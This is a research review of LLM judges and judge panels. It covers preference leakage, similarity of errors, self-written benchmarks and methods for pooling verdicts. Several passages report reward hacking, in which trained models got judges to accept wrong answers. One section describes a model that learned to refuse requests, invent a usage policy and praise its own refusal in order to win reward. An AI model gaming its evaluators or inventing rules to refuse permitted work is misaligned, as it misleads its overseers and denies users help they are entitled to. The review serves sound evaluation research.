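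The scores also depend on the wording of the judges' instructions. When Li and colleagues changed the wording, the score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7 to 38.7 percent on Arena-Hard and fell from 18.4 to 16.5 percent on AlpacaEval.

### How close the tie has to be

Li and colleagues distinguished three ways a judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data. The two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other, or they can belong to the same family. The researchers compared these relationships using Mistral student models and judges from the GPT and Gemini families.

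| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

To test whether the preference is inherited, researchers had a student model write answers and trained a new Mistral model on them. The original teachers then judged the new model. Their preference hardly weakened, even though they had written none of the new model's training answers. Such a tie could therefore pass through several models and be very hard to trace.

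The older judges in the last row were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They may have been less consistent than the newer ones, which would pull win rates toward one half and lower the score even if their preference were just as strong.

Copying a teacher's answers seems to transmit its preferences to a student far more than learning from its choices does. The score was 23.6 percent when students learned to reproduce the teacher's answers. It was 5.2 percent when the teacher only chose the better of two answers and students learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers more likely. It was −2.7 percent when a model had four of the teacher's answers in its prompt but no further training.

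The researchers also replaced part of the teacher's data with answers written by people or by a mix of other models, leaving the teacher's share at 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of a fixed total of 30,000 answers. The score rose with the teacher's share, with no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared. Smaller students tended to have higher scores, though the trend was irregular.

### What the judges respond to

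The teacher models, acting as judges, could not reliably identify their students' answers. GPT-4o and Gemini were right in 41 to 53 percent of cases, about the same as guessing. Llama was right in 42 percent of cases when shown one answer and 30 percent when shown two. A small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, so the answers did carry traces of the teachers.

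Style and formatting seem to be part of the explanation. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8 percent, and removing the distinctive wording to 11.2 percent. The reductions were smaller for Llama and Gemini. The answers may also have become more alike in general, as in the rewriting test by Chen, Wang and colleagues.

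Paraphrasing did not help in a separate test that compared GPT-4's verdicts with human labels. The test measured the gap between GPT-4's errors in favour of related answers and its errors against them. This gap was 17.8 without paraphrasing and 18.7 with it. Telling GPT-4 to be impartial also left the gap almost unchanged, but correcting its verdicts with human-labelled examples of similar comparisons lowered it to 7.3.

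The evidence from real leaderboards is thin. With a GPT-4 model as the judge, AlpacaEval 2.0 ranked three Vicuna models, which had learned from GPT output, an average of 1.33 places higher than Chatbot Arena did. So small a difference across three models can't establish much, especially as the two leaderboards use different questions.

### Why excluding the same brand does not help

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the usual advice to choose a judge from a different family than the system it evaluates. That rule would allow GPT-4o to judge the Mistral student whose training data it wrote, because the student still counts as a Mistral model, but would exclude a Mistral judge that wrote none of that data. In every experiment by Li and colleagues, the judge and the student came from different families.

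A tester could instead exclude every judge from the teacher's company, but this would treat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o alike despite their very different leakage scores. The tester would also need to know which model was the teacher, and most developers do not disclose their training data. A candidate may also have had several teachers. If its developer used answers from GPT, Gemini and Claude models, all three judges on a panel with one from each family could favour it, and pooling their verdicts would not cancel the bias.

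A judge's preferences can also change when its developer retrains it under the same name. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), fine-tuning Llama judges reduced their preference for Llama's summaries, most of all when the training data came from people.

The main judges in the preference leakage study date from 2024, and no one seems to have published a replication with current models. The effect is well supported for the older judges, but its size in current models is unknown.

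### Judges and candidates that make the same mistakes

Even when training data is secret, a tester can measure how similarly two models behave. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed one such measure, CAPA, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It starts from how often two models choose the same answer to multiple-choice questions and corrects for their accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree just because both are right.

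Suppose the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has n options. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they will agree at a rate of

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1).

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The similarity is then

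CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For example, suppose each question has five options and two models are each right 80 percent of the time. If their answers were independent, they would agree on 0.64 + 0.04 / 4 = 0.65, or 65 percent, of questions. If they actually agree on 79 percent, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.40. Two models that are each right half the time would have the same similarity if they agreed on about 59 percent. Unlike a count of shared errors, CAPA also distinguishes two models that choose the same wrong option from two that choose different ones.

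Goel and colleagues applied the measure to nine judges and 39 candidates on 8,707 difficult questions. The candidates answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers calculated similarity and accuracy from the multiple-choice answers, and the judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer.

Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was higher, at 51 percent against 41. Across all the candidates, the correlation between a judge's scores and the candidates' similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate candidates both earn higher scores and resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for the candidates' accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and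 0.65, and all nine remained statistically significant.

This does not show that judges prefer similar models, because they may only be accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves, as judges did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The control for accuracy may also be imperfect, because it uses multiple-choice results to predict scores for free text. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

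They also grouped 130 models from a public leaderboard by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. Kim and colleagues had found the same pattern in their larger sets of models. If this pattern continues, it will become harder to find an accurate judge whose mistakes differ from those of the best candidates.

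Similarity is probably a better guide than brand to whether a judge will accept a candidate's mistakes. It can reveal connections between models that developers haven't disclosed, and it comes in degrees. But CAPA measures similarity by comparing the options that models choose, not how they write. A Mistral student might keep Mistral's mistakes while learning GPT-4o's style, and CAPA could then miss the connection to GPT-4o that leads to preference leakage. A classifier like the one that identified the students could detect similarities in style. Goel and colleagues did not test whether similarity predicts preference leakage, so it can't yet replace knowing a model's training history. Similarity also can't reveal a commercial interest, and the brand name is still the obvious place to look for one.

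### Judges that supplied the training reward

When a judge supplies the reward in a candidate's training, any kinds of wrong answer that it accepts can become more common.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics questions, judge its own answers without a reference answer, and train on its verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. In a control that rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated.

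Other judges then marked the model's wrong answers. The last column of the table below shows the rise in each judge's acceptance rate as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, if a judge already accepted 65.1 percent, its rate could rise by at most 34.9 points.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (supplied the reward) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 73% |
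| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 17% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma unanimous | 43.8% | 55.2% | 20% |

Model family did not reliably predict which judges would resist. Llama did much better than the Qwen judges, but Gemma did no better than Qwen3-8B. These results come from the mildest of three training runs, and even there the unanimous panel accepted over half the wrong answers. Across all three runs, it accepted an average of 65 percent.

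Training a model with the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56 to 85 percent. A panel that has supplied the reward is no longer an outside check on the trained model, however varied its members are.

Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without step-by-step reasoning. When the model could reason, it was right about 84 percent of the time, and the judge's acceptance rate exceeded that accuracy by only 8.6 points because there were few wrong answers left to accept. The judge also accepted far fewer wrong answers, only 1.2 percent, when it had to write down its own answer first, though this works only if the judge can solve the problem.

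Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on the same kind of question, using several judges as the reward. When the 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained with judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters, wrong acceptances rose by 37 percent of the possible increase with a Qwen judge, 67 percent with a Llama judge and 85 percent with an OLMo judge. The related Qwen judge was therefore the hardest to exploit, probably because it was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. All the trained models were Qwen models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a shared model family from that of the judge's ability.

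Wang also had an unrelated judge, Llama-3.2-3B, re-mark wrong answers that the Qwen judges had come to accept. Answers developed against the smallest Qwen judge barely raised Llama's marks, while those developed against the two larger ones produced 7 to 36 percent of the possible rise. An outside judge can thus catch many of the mistakes a training judge misses, but it may catch a smaller share of them when the training judge is better.

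The same problem occurs when judges use a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained with one judge and then evaluated by a panel of three others from different families. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 percent under a weak medical judge. A strong judge produced no such trend, but judges that did not use the rubric still preferred the original model on 78.4 percent of prompts, because the rubric left out important kinds of failure.

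### Judges that write the test

A developer can have one model write the questions, answer them and grade every model's answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text ranked its translations. The table gives the average ranks, where lower is better.

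| Translator | Test by Gemini | Test by GPT | Test by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own test. Claude ranked itself 0.55 places better than the other two ranked it on average. The gap was 0.29 places for GPT and 0.26 for Gemini.

To separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it, Xu and colleagues scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a specialised program that was not one of the three models. The advantages fell to 0.09 places for Claude, 0.24 for GPT and 0.12 for Gemini. Most of GPT's advantage therefore came from writing the test, and most of Claude's from grading it. Google makes both MetricX-QE and Gemini, so the check is not fully independent.

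A model can have an advantage on a translation test it wrote itself, because models write poorly in languages they know less well. For example, 22.3 percent of Gemini's texts contained ten or more repeated four-word sequences. The model that wrote such a text translated it better than its rivals did. A model gained a further advantage when it wrote a reference translation together with the text, because it then tended to write texts that it could translate easily.

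The bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English. On open-ended English prompts, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude. GPT ranked itself 0.2 places better than the other two models ranked it, but it also gave both of them better ranks, which a judge can do by declaring more ties. Using the other two models as the standard can also mislead, because if they share a preference, the third will look biased even when its judgment is sound.

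### Gold labels that come from models

When human labels cost too much, researchers often treat a strong model's verdicts as the correct, or "gold", labels. Any judge that shares that model's mistakes will then look more accurate than it is.

Suppose the gold labels come from a model that is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no items. An unrelated judge is right on 85, and its errors are independent of the model's, so the two agree on about 71 items. A related judge is right on only 80, but it shares 15 of its 20 errors with the model, so those two agree on 90. Anyone who chose between the judges by their agreement with the gold labels would pick the less accurate one. A panel of related judges would appear accurate and unanimous.

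In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. Those judges then supplied the reward for training further models, including Llama-3.1-8B. gpt-oss-120b also graded the results, so it was judging models whose training it had indirectly shaped.

When the Qwen3 judges gave scores without reasoning, the models trained with them earned ever higher rewards, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, eventually fell, which exposed the problem. When the judges had also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models very highly, so by the gold standard the training had worked.

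Liu and colleagues then read the answers and found that the Llama model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge of the newer Arena-Hard-V2, where the model won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 was a second judge, but it may be related to gpt-oss-120b, since OpenAI made both.

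## Which judges and voting rules make a panel's verdict more trustworthy?

When a judge is related to a candidate, the simplest remedy is recusal, which means leaving that judge out when scoring that candidate. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a strong recent reason for it. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, answered 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. All eight favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did.

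A little of that gap comes from the other judges, because each also moved its own answer up and so pushed the rest down. If every judge raises its own answer by x positions, it lowers the other seven by x/7 on average. The gap is then x + x/7, or 8x/7, which means each judge raises its own answer by about 1.07 positions.

A candidate's own judge improves its average rank by 0.15 positions (1.22 / 8) on the full panel of eight, and would improve it by about 0.41 on a panel of three. Recusing only the candidate itself would leave any family preference in place, because the other seven judges include another model from its family.

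### Recusal and differences in strictness

Recusal can create a new problem because the candidates no longer face the same judges. Suppose candidates A, B and C are equally good, and each has a sibling on a panel of three. The judges usually give scores of 8, 7 and 6, and each adds 0.5 for its own sibling.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's sibling | 8.5 | 8 | 8 |
| B's sibling | 7 | 7.5 | 7 |
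| C's sibling | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Mean of all three | 7.17 | 7.17 | 7.17 |
| Mean with recusal | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

The full panel treats the candidates alike, because each gets one bonus. With recusal, C beats A by one point, because A has lost its most generous judge and C has lost its harshest. The bonus raised a candidate's average by only 0.17 points, so recusal introduced a difference six times as large as the one it removed. A benchmark that averages the remaining scores after a recusal, as *DLawBench* does, can have this problem whenever its judges differ in strictness.

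Centring fixes this by subtracting each judge's average score from every score that judge gave. The three averages are 8.17, 7.17 and 6.17, so after centring, every judge's score is +0.33 for its own sibling and −0.17 for each of the other two candidates. With recusal, A, B and C tie at −0.17.

For this to work, each judge must also score its sibling, but that score is used only to calculate the judge's average. Otherwise, a judge with a strong sibling would have too low an average, and the other candidates it scored would look better than they should.

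Centring does not fully remove the effect of unequal preferences. If A's sibling added 1.5 points instead of 0.5, A would lead by 0.33 on the full panel and still by 0.17 after centring and recusal. A regression would remove the rest if it were fitted only to scores from unrelated judges, with one term for each judge's strictness and one for each candidate's quality.

Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem of differing strictness, since both candidates face the same judges. But the organiser then has to recuse any judge related to either candidate, which leaves only one judge for A against B. Recusal can also discard a lot of data. In Han and Kim's study of Chatbot Arena, excluding comparisons that involved a judge's own provider would have removed 31 to 63 percent of the comparisons.

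An organiser can exclude a judge related to a candidate only if it knows about the relationship. Preference leakage can tie a judge to a candidate from another company, so the organiser also needs to know the source of the candidate's training data. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of an AI coach for dental hygiene, shows how to disclose these ties by listing whether each judge shares a family with the model under test and, separately, whether it shares one with the source of the training data.

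### Family-balanced panels

The full panel in the example is balanced by family, like the reference panel that Awuni and colleagues used. Each candidate has one judge from its own family on the panel, so the bonuses cancel without any recusal.

Judges' preferences for their own families do not cancel for a candidate with no relative on the panel. If D is as good as A, B and C, the judges give it 8, 7 and 6, for a mean of 7.0 against the others' 7.17. The average lift in the four-family experiment implies that each judge adds about 5 points to its own family's support in pairwise contests. An outsider would then lose 5/4, or 1.25 points, against every family represented on a panel of four. Outsiders are likely to come from small or new developers whose models few people use as judges. Combining recusal with centring protects them, and gives all four candidates in the example the same score.

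Balance also works only if every judge favours its own family equally. In the four-family experiment, Gemma's lift was more than twice Llama's, so a balanced panel would still have helped Gemma against Llama. Balance can also force an organiser to include a poor judge, such as Gemma's, which has a strong position bias.

### Averages that withstand a failed judge

Some judges fail outright, for instance by returning a reply that the scoring program cannot read and may record as zero. *RoPoLL* reports that this happened on 0.6 percent of items in one dataset and 3.4 percent in another, and on 33 percent for the smallest judge.

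One proposal is to replace the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. When each judge gives one score, this is the ordinary median. When judges score several qualities, the geometric median treats each judge's scores as one point. Suppose two judges give an answer 4 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and the third judge's unreadable reply is recorded as 0 for both. The mean is 2.67 for each quality, and the geometric median is 4.

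The geometric median assumes that fewer than half the judges fail, so it breaks down if two judges on a panel of three fail. When 30 percent of the scores were replaced with random extremes, its error for the 38-billion-parameter panel was 19 percent lower than the mean's. On clean data, its error was at most 6.4 percent higher than the mean's, and typically about 1 percent higher.

The gain depends on the kind of failure. When the researchers replaced scores with zeros, which unreadable replies produced in practice, the two averages differed little. An organiser can also detect an unreadable reply and ask the judge again. Taking an ordinary median for each quality separately worked about as well, except when the false scores were high on some qualities and low on others.

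A median does not remove family preference, and can make it worse. In the example above, the median score is 7.5 for B and 7 for A, C and D. B's sibling normally gives the middle score, so the median rises by the full bonus it gives B, whereas the mean would rise by only a third of it. Centring the scores first solves this too. Each candidate then has at most one inflated score out of three, which doesn't affect the median, and all four candidates tie.

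### Rankings that estimate each judge's reliability

Most judges do not fail outright but are better or worse at telling answers apart. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to allow for this. Let s be the logarithm of a candidate's strength, and let γ measure how sharply judge k distinguishes between candidates. The probability that this judge prefers candidate i to candidate j is

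1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

If i's strength exceeds j's by 1, a judge with a γ of 3 prefers i 95 percent of the time, a judge with a γ of 1 prefers it 73 percent of the time, and a judge with a γ of 0.05 is practically guessing. The fitting procedure estimates the strengths and the γ values together from the verdicts, without human labels, and a judge with a low γ has little influence on the ranking.

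With ten judges and 20 older models from Chatbot Arena, the method raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where the researchers expected it to be. But GPT-4's estimated strength was 0.728 and Claude-v1's was 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21, so the data don't show which was stronger.

In another test, where six of the eight judges were weak, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.92. This rise overstates the improvement, because the researchers compared both rankings with one that their own method had produced from more data.

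Ignoring differences between judges also makes a ranking look too certain. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the standard model's confidence intervals missed the true strengths more often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate.

The method assumes that judges err independently after accounting for their reliability. Without labels, it can measure reliability only as agreement with the ranking that the judges jointly support. If most of the panel favors long answers, a judge that ignores length will get a low γ. A tester with human labels can avoid this by adjusting each judge's stated probabilities to match those labels before pooling, as one method in *Who can we trust?* (2026) does.

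### Pooling judges that make the same mistakes

Weighting judges by their accuracy recovered little on Kohli's nine-judge panel, where the main problem was shared errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) directly models the dependence between judges' votes, using a type of model from physics that describes how neighbouring magnets influence one another.

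Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j marks an answer correct and 0 if not. The fullest version of the model gives

log(P(correct) / P(incorrect)) = b + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ cⱼₖJⱼJₖ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of judges. The a terms weight the individual votes, and the c terms add or subtract something when two judges both vote "correct". If two judges nearly always approve the same answers whether or not those are right, the model can count their agreement as little more than one vote.

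Agreement can be informative even when the individual votes are not. Suppose every judge marks as "correct" half of all right answers and half of all wrong ones, but the judges vote together on right answers and independently on wrong ones. Counting votes is then useless, but a unanimous vote suggests that the answer is right, even if every judge voted "incorrect".

A simpler version assumes that judges influence one another the same way on right and wrong answers. The c terms then drop out, leaving a weighted vote whose weights account for the overlap among judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested both versions with ten judges, which decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate.

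| Pooling method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted majority | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising, simpler version | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising, full version | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

Modelling the dependence between judges added 6 to 10 points over using weights alone. On the summaries, weights alone produced a large gain, probably for a different reason. About half the summaries were wrong and a simple majority vote did little better than guessing, so the judges may have shared a bias towards one of the two answers, which weights and a new threshold can correct.

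The method needs a lot of data. Ten judges form 45 pairs, and the full version has 111 numbers to estimate. The researchers fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items, but an organiser may have only a few hundred questions. Without labels, the method also has to assume that the main division it finds in the votes is between right and wrong answers.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses that assumption more explicitly. It treats judges' scores as the result of several hidden factors: quality, and perhaps others such as length or formatting, which can raise many judges' scores at once. The method uses correlations between judges' scores to separate the links between particular judges from the factors that affect the whole panel, then scores each answer on the quality factor alone.

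The usual version assumes that the strongest factor is quality. If the judges respond more to length than to quality, it will reward length. A few human-rated answers can show which factor is quality, so the organiser may need human labels after all.

Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 small judges on 12 datasets. On the six with numerical scores, their method had an average error 5 to 33 percent lower than that of a plain average. Their headline figure of 26.8 percent comes from comparing the method with majority voting on one of those six datasets. A plain average was already much better than majority voting there, and the method's gain over the plain average was 9 percent.

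The version designed for data with two possible verdicts beat the plain average on all six such datasets, by 1 to 13 points. The other version did worse than the average on three of them, and on one it fell from 63 to 54 percent, so choosing the wrong version can reduce accuracy. The method also reduced the effect of superficial changes. When the researchers added a fake citation to an answer, the plain average moved by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale and the new method's score moved by 0.23.

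### A minority veto

When all the judges are biased in the same direction, an organiser can change the number of votes needed for a verdict. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied judges that approve too readily. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then marked each piece of feedback valid or invalid. Most models recognised over 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback.

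A majority vote of 14 judges caught 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback, so Jain and colleagues let a minority reject an item. When four votes were enough to reject, the panel caught 30.9 percent and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. The four-vote rule also reduced the largest error in estimating what share of each model's feedback was valid, from 4.8 percentage points to 2.8.

That small error hides many mistakes on individual items. About 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so among 1,000 items the veto would wrongly reject 42 valid ones and wrongly accept 52 invalid ones. These mistakes nearly cancel out, so the panel's estimate is 93.5 percent valid when the true figure is 92.5. If a much worse model produced 30 percent invalid feedback and the panel's error rates stayed the same, the estimate would be about 88 percent valid instead of 70.

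A veto also changes how the panel's composition matters, because the strictest few judges decide the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, caught 53.5 percent of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8 percent of the valid feedback. Four judges like it could reject much of what the other ten approved. No threshold can catch the roughly one quarter of invalid items that every judge accepted.

The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number. Labels allow a more direct correction. If a judge accepts a share a of valid items and a share b of invalid ones, and marks a share P of a candidate's items valid, then the true share is

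g = (P − b) / (a − b).

For a judge with a = 0.96 and b = 0.75, an error of one point in P shifts g by almost five points, so a single such judge is of little use. Fitting all 14 judges together, with labels for five models' feedback, reduced the largest error on a sixth model to 1.2 points. The largest error was 15.8 points with no labels, and with labels for one model the method did about as well as the veto. Labelling five models' feedback took around 200 hours. The correction also assumes that a and b are the same for every candidate, which is untrue of a judge that favours models from its own family.

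### Unanimous committees for generated code

A company that runs code written by a model may want approval from every judge, because a bad program can do more damage than an unnecessary review. Ullah and Serwadda tested this rule in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), using database queries that six open-weight models had written for 82 tasks. The same six models served as judges, in every possible committee of one to six. The researchers ran the queries on ten databases to find out which were right.

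Each committee's score is the share of correct queries it accepted minus the share of incorrect ones it accepted. A perfect committee scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0. The best single judges scored just under 0.4, and some judges accepted more than 60 percent of the incorrect queries. The best committees of two or three did slightly better. Committees of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but also rejected more correct ones, because each added member could veto a query.

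The best committee depended on which model had written the code. The judge gpt-oss-120b scored just under 0.4 across all the queries, but over 0.8 on those written by CodeLlama-34B. Some pairs of judges scored nearly 1 on one model's queries and far lower on another's. Letting a model judge its own code helped with the strongest models, but CodeLlama scored about zero on its own queries.

Ullah and Serwadda recommend testing a committee on the particular model whose code it will review. This is sensible, but 82 queries are too few for such a test because the strongest models got almost every query right. If a model made only four mistakes, each one the committee caught would change the committee's score by 0.25.

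Shared errors also weaken unanimous verdicts, as they did on Kohli's panel. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small judges check factual claims, some with an altered number or name. The three unanimously accepted claims with an altered number 3 times as often as independent judges with the same error rates would have, and claims with an altered name 18 times as often. The errors in the two tests were about equally correlated, but the ratio tends to be larger when each judge makes few errors, because independent judges would then almost never all err together. The larger ratio for names therefore does not mean that the judges missed more of them.

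When Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a trusted reference text for each claim and kept the voting rule unchanged, the judges never unanimously accepted a false claim. Where good references exist, supplying them may improve verdicts more than any new voting rule, though the benefit depends on the references being correct.

### Choosing a panel after seeing the results

Each of these remedies gives the organiser another choice, and an organiser who tries several panels and reports only one can often choose the winner. The *ProactBench* results show how easily this can happen, since anyone can use the three judges' published scores for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-397B to calculate what other panels would have decided.

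| Panel | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-397B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.2 | 62.1 | GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.7 | 64.6 | Qwen |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.8 | 64.6 | Qwen |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude, mean | 66.5 | 63.4 | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi, mean | 64.5 | 63.4 | GPT-5.5 |
| Claude and Kimi, mean | 61.8 | 64.6 | Qwen |
| All three, mean | 64.2 | 63.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| All three, one vote each | 1 vote | 2 votes | Qwen |

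Four of the eight panels favour Qwen and four favour GPT-5.5, and an organiser could defend any of them. To make Qwen win, the organiser could exclude GPT-5.4 as a judge because it is related to GPT-5.5. An organiser who preferred GPT-5.5 could choose the mean because it uses more information than a vote. This example has only three judges and two voting rules, and a larger pool of judges allows more panels. The six judges in the study of code committees can form 63.

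Choosing a panel for its result can mislead even when no judge is biased. If 20 panels each measured the gap between two equal candidates with independent random errors, the panel most favourable to the organiser's preferred candidate would show it ahead by about 1.9 standard errors on average. Real panels share members and errors, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still favour that candidate.

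### Safeguards

The most direct protection is to fix the panel before collecting verdicts. The plan should state the exact model versions, the instructions, the pooling rule, how to treat ties and unreadable replies, and when a judge may be dropped. Zhou and Lin fixed their thresholds for a risky panel on 9 June 2026, before testing them on new material. Awuni and colleagues set their exclusion rules in advance, so their removal of Falcon raises less suspicion than it would if they had decided on it after seeing the results.

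They also divided their 200 prompts at random into 134 for exploration and 66 for confirmation. An organiser can choose a panel the same way, comparing panels on the first set and reporting the winner's results only on the second. This removes the benefit of a lucky choice but not a consistent bias, because a judge that favours one model family on the first set will also favour it on the second. A public plan doesn't help much either if the organiser already knows the judges' leanings from earlier tests. Someone without a stake in the result would have to choose the judges.

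Publishing every judge's votes lets outsiders apply other voting rules to them, as in the table above. *RoPoLL* provides the original replies and the extracted scores for about 28,000 judgments, so readers can also check the extraction for errors. Publication takes almost no extra work once the judgments exist, though it can expose test questions that the organiser wants to keep secret.

Reporting the result with each judge removed in turn shows whether the verdict depends on one of them. In the *ProactBench* example, removing GPT-5.4 from the three-judge mean changes the winner, while removing either of the others does not. If a panel has several judges from one family, the organiser should remove them together, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did in their study of family preference, where they removed each family's judgments and answers in turn. The check requires no new judgments, but it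 can't detect a mistake that all the judges share.

An organiser needs outside evidence to tell which judges are accurate, usually a small set of answers with human labels. With 200 labels, the estimated accuracy of a judge that is right 85 percent of the time has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify a very poor judge but not to rank several good ones.

The labelled set's composition matters as much as its size. If 7.5 percent of answers are bad, as in the feedback on students' programs, a random sample of 200 will include about 15 bad ones, and the estimated share of bad answers that a judge catches will have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Zhou and Lin made half of their labelled claims false for this or a similar reason, and used 300 of the claims to decide whether a panel's agreement needed checking against references. Detecting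 family preference also requires enough bad answers from each judge's own model family to compare with bad answers from other families.
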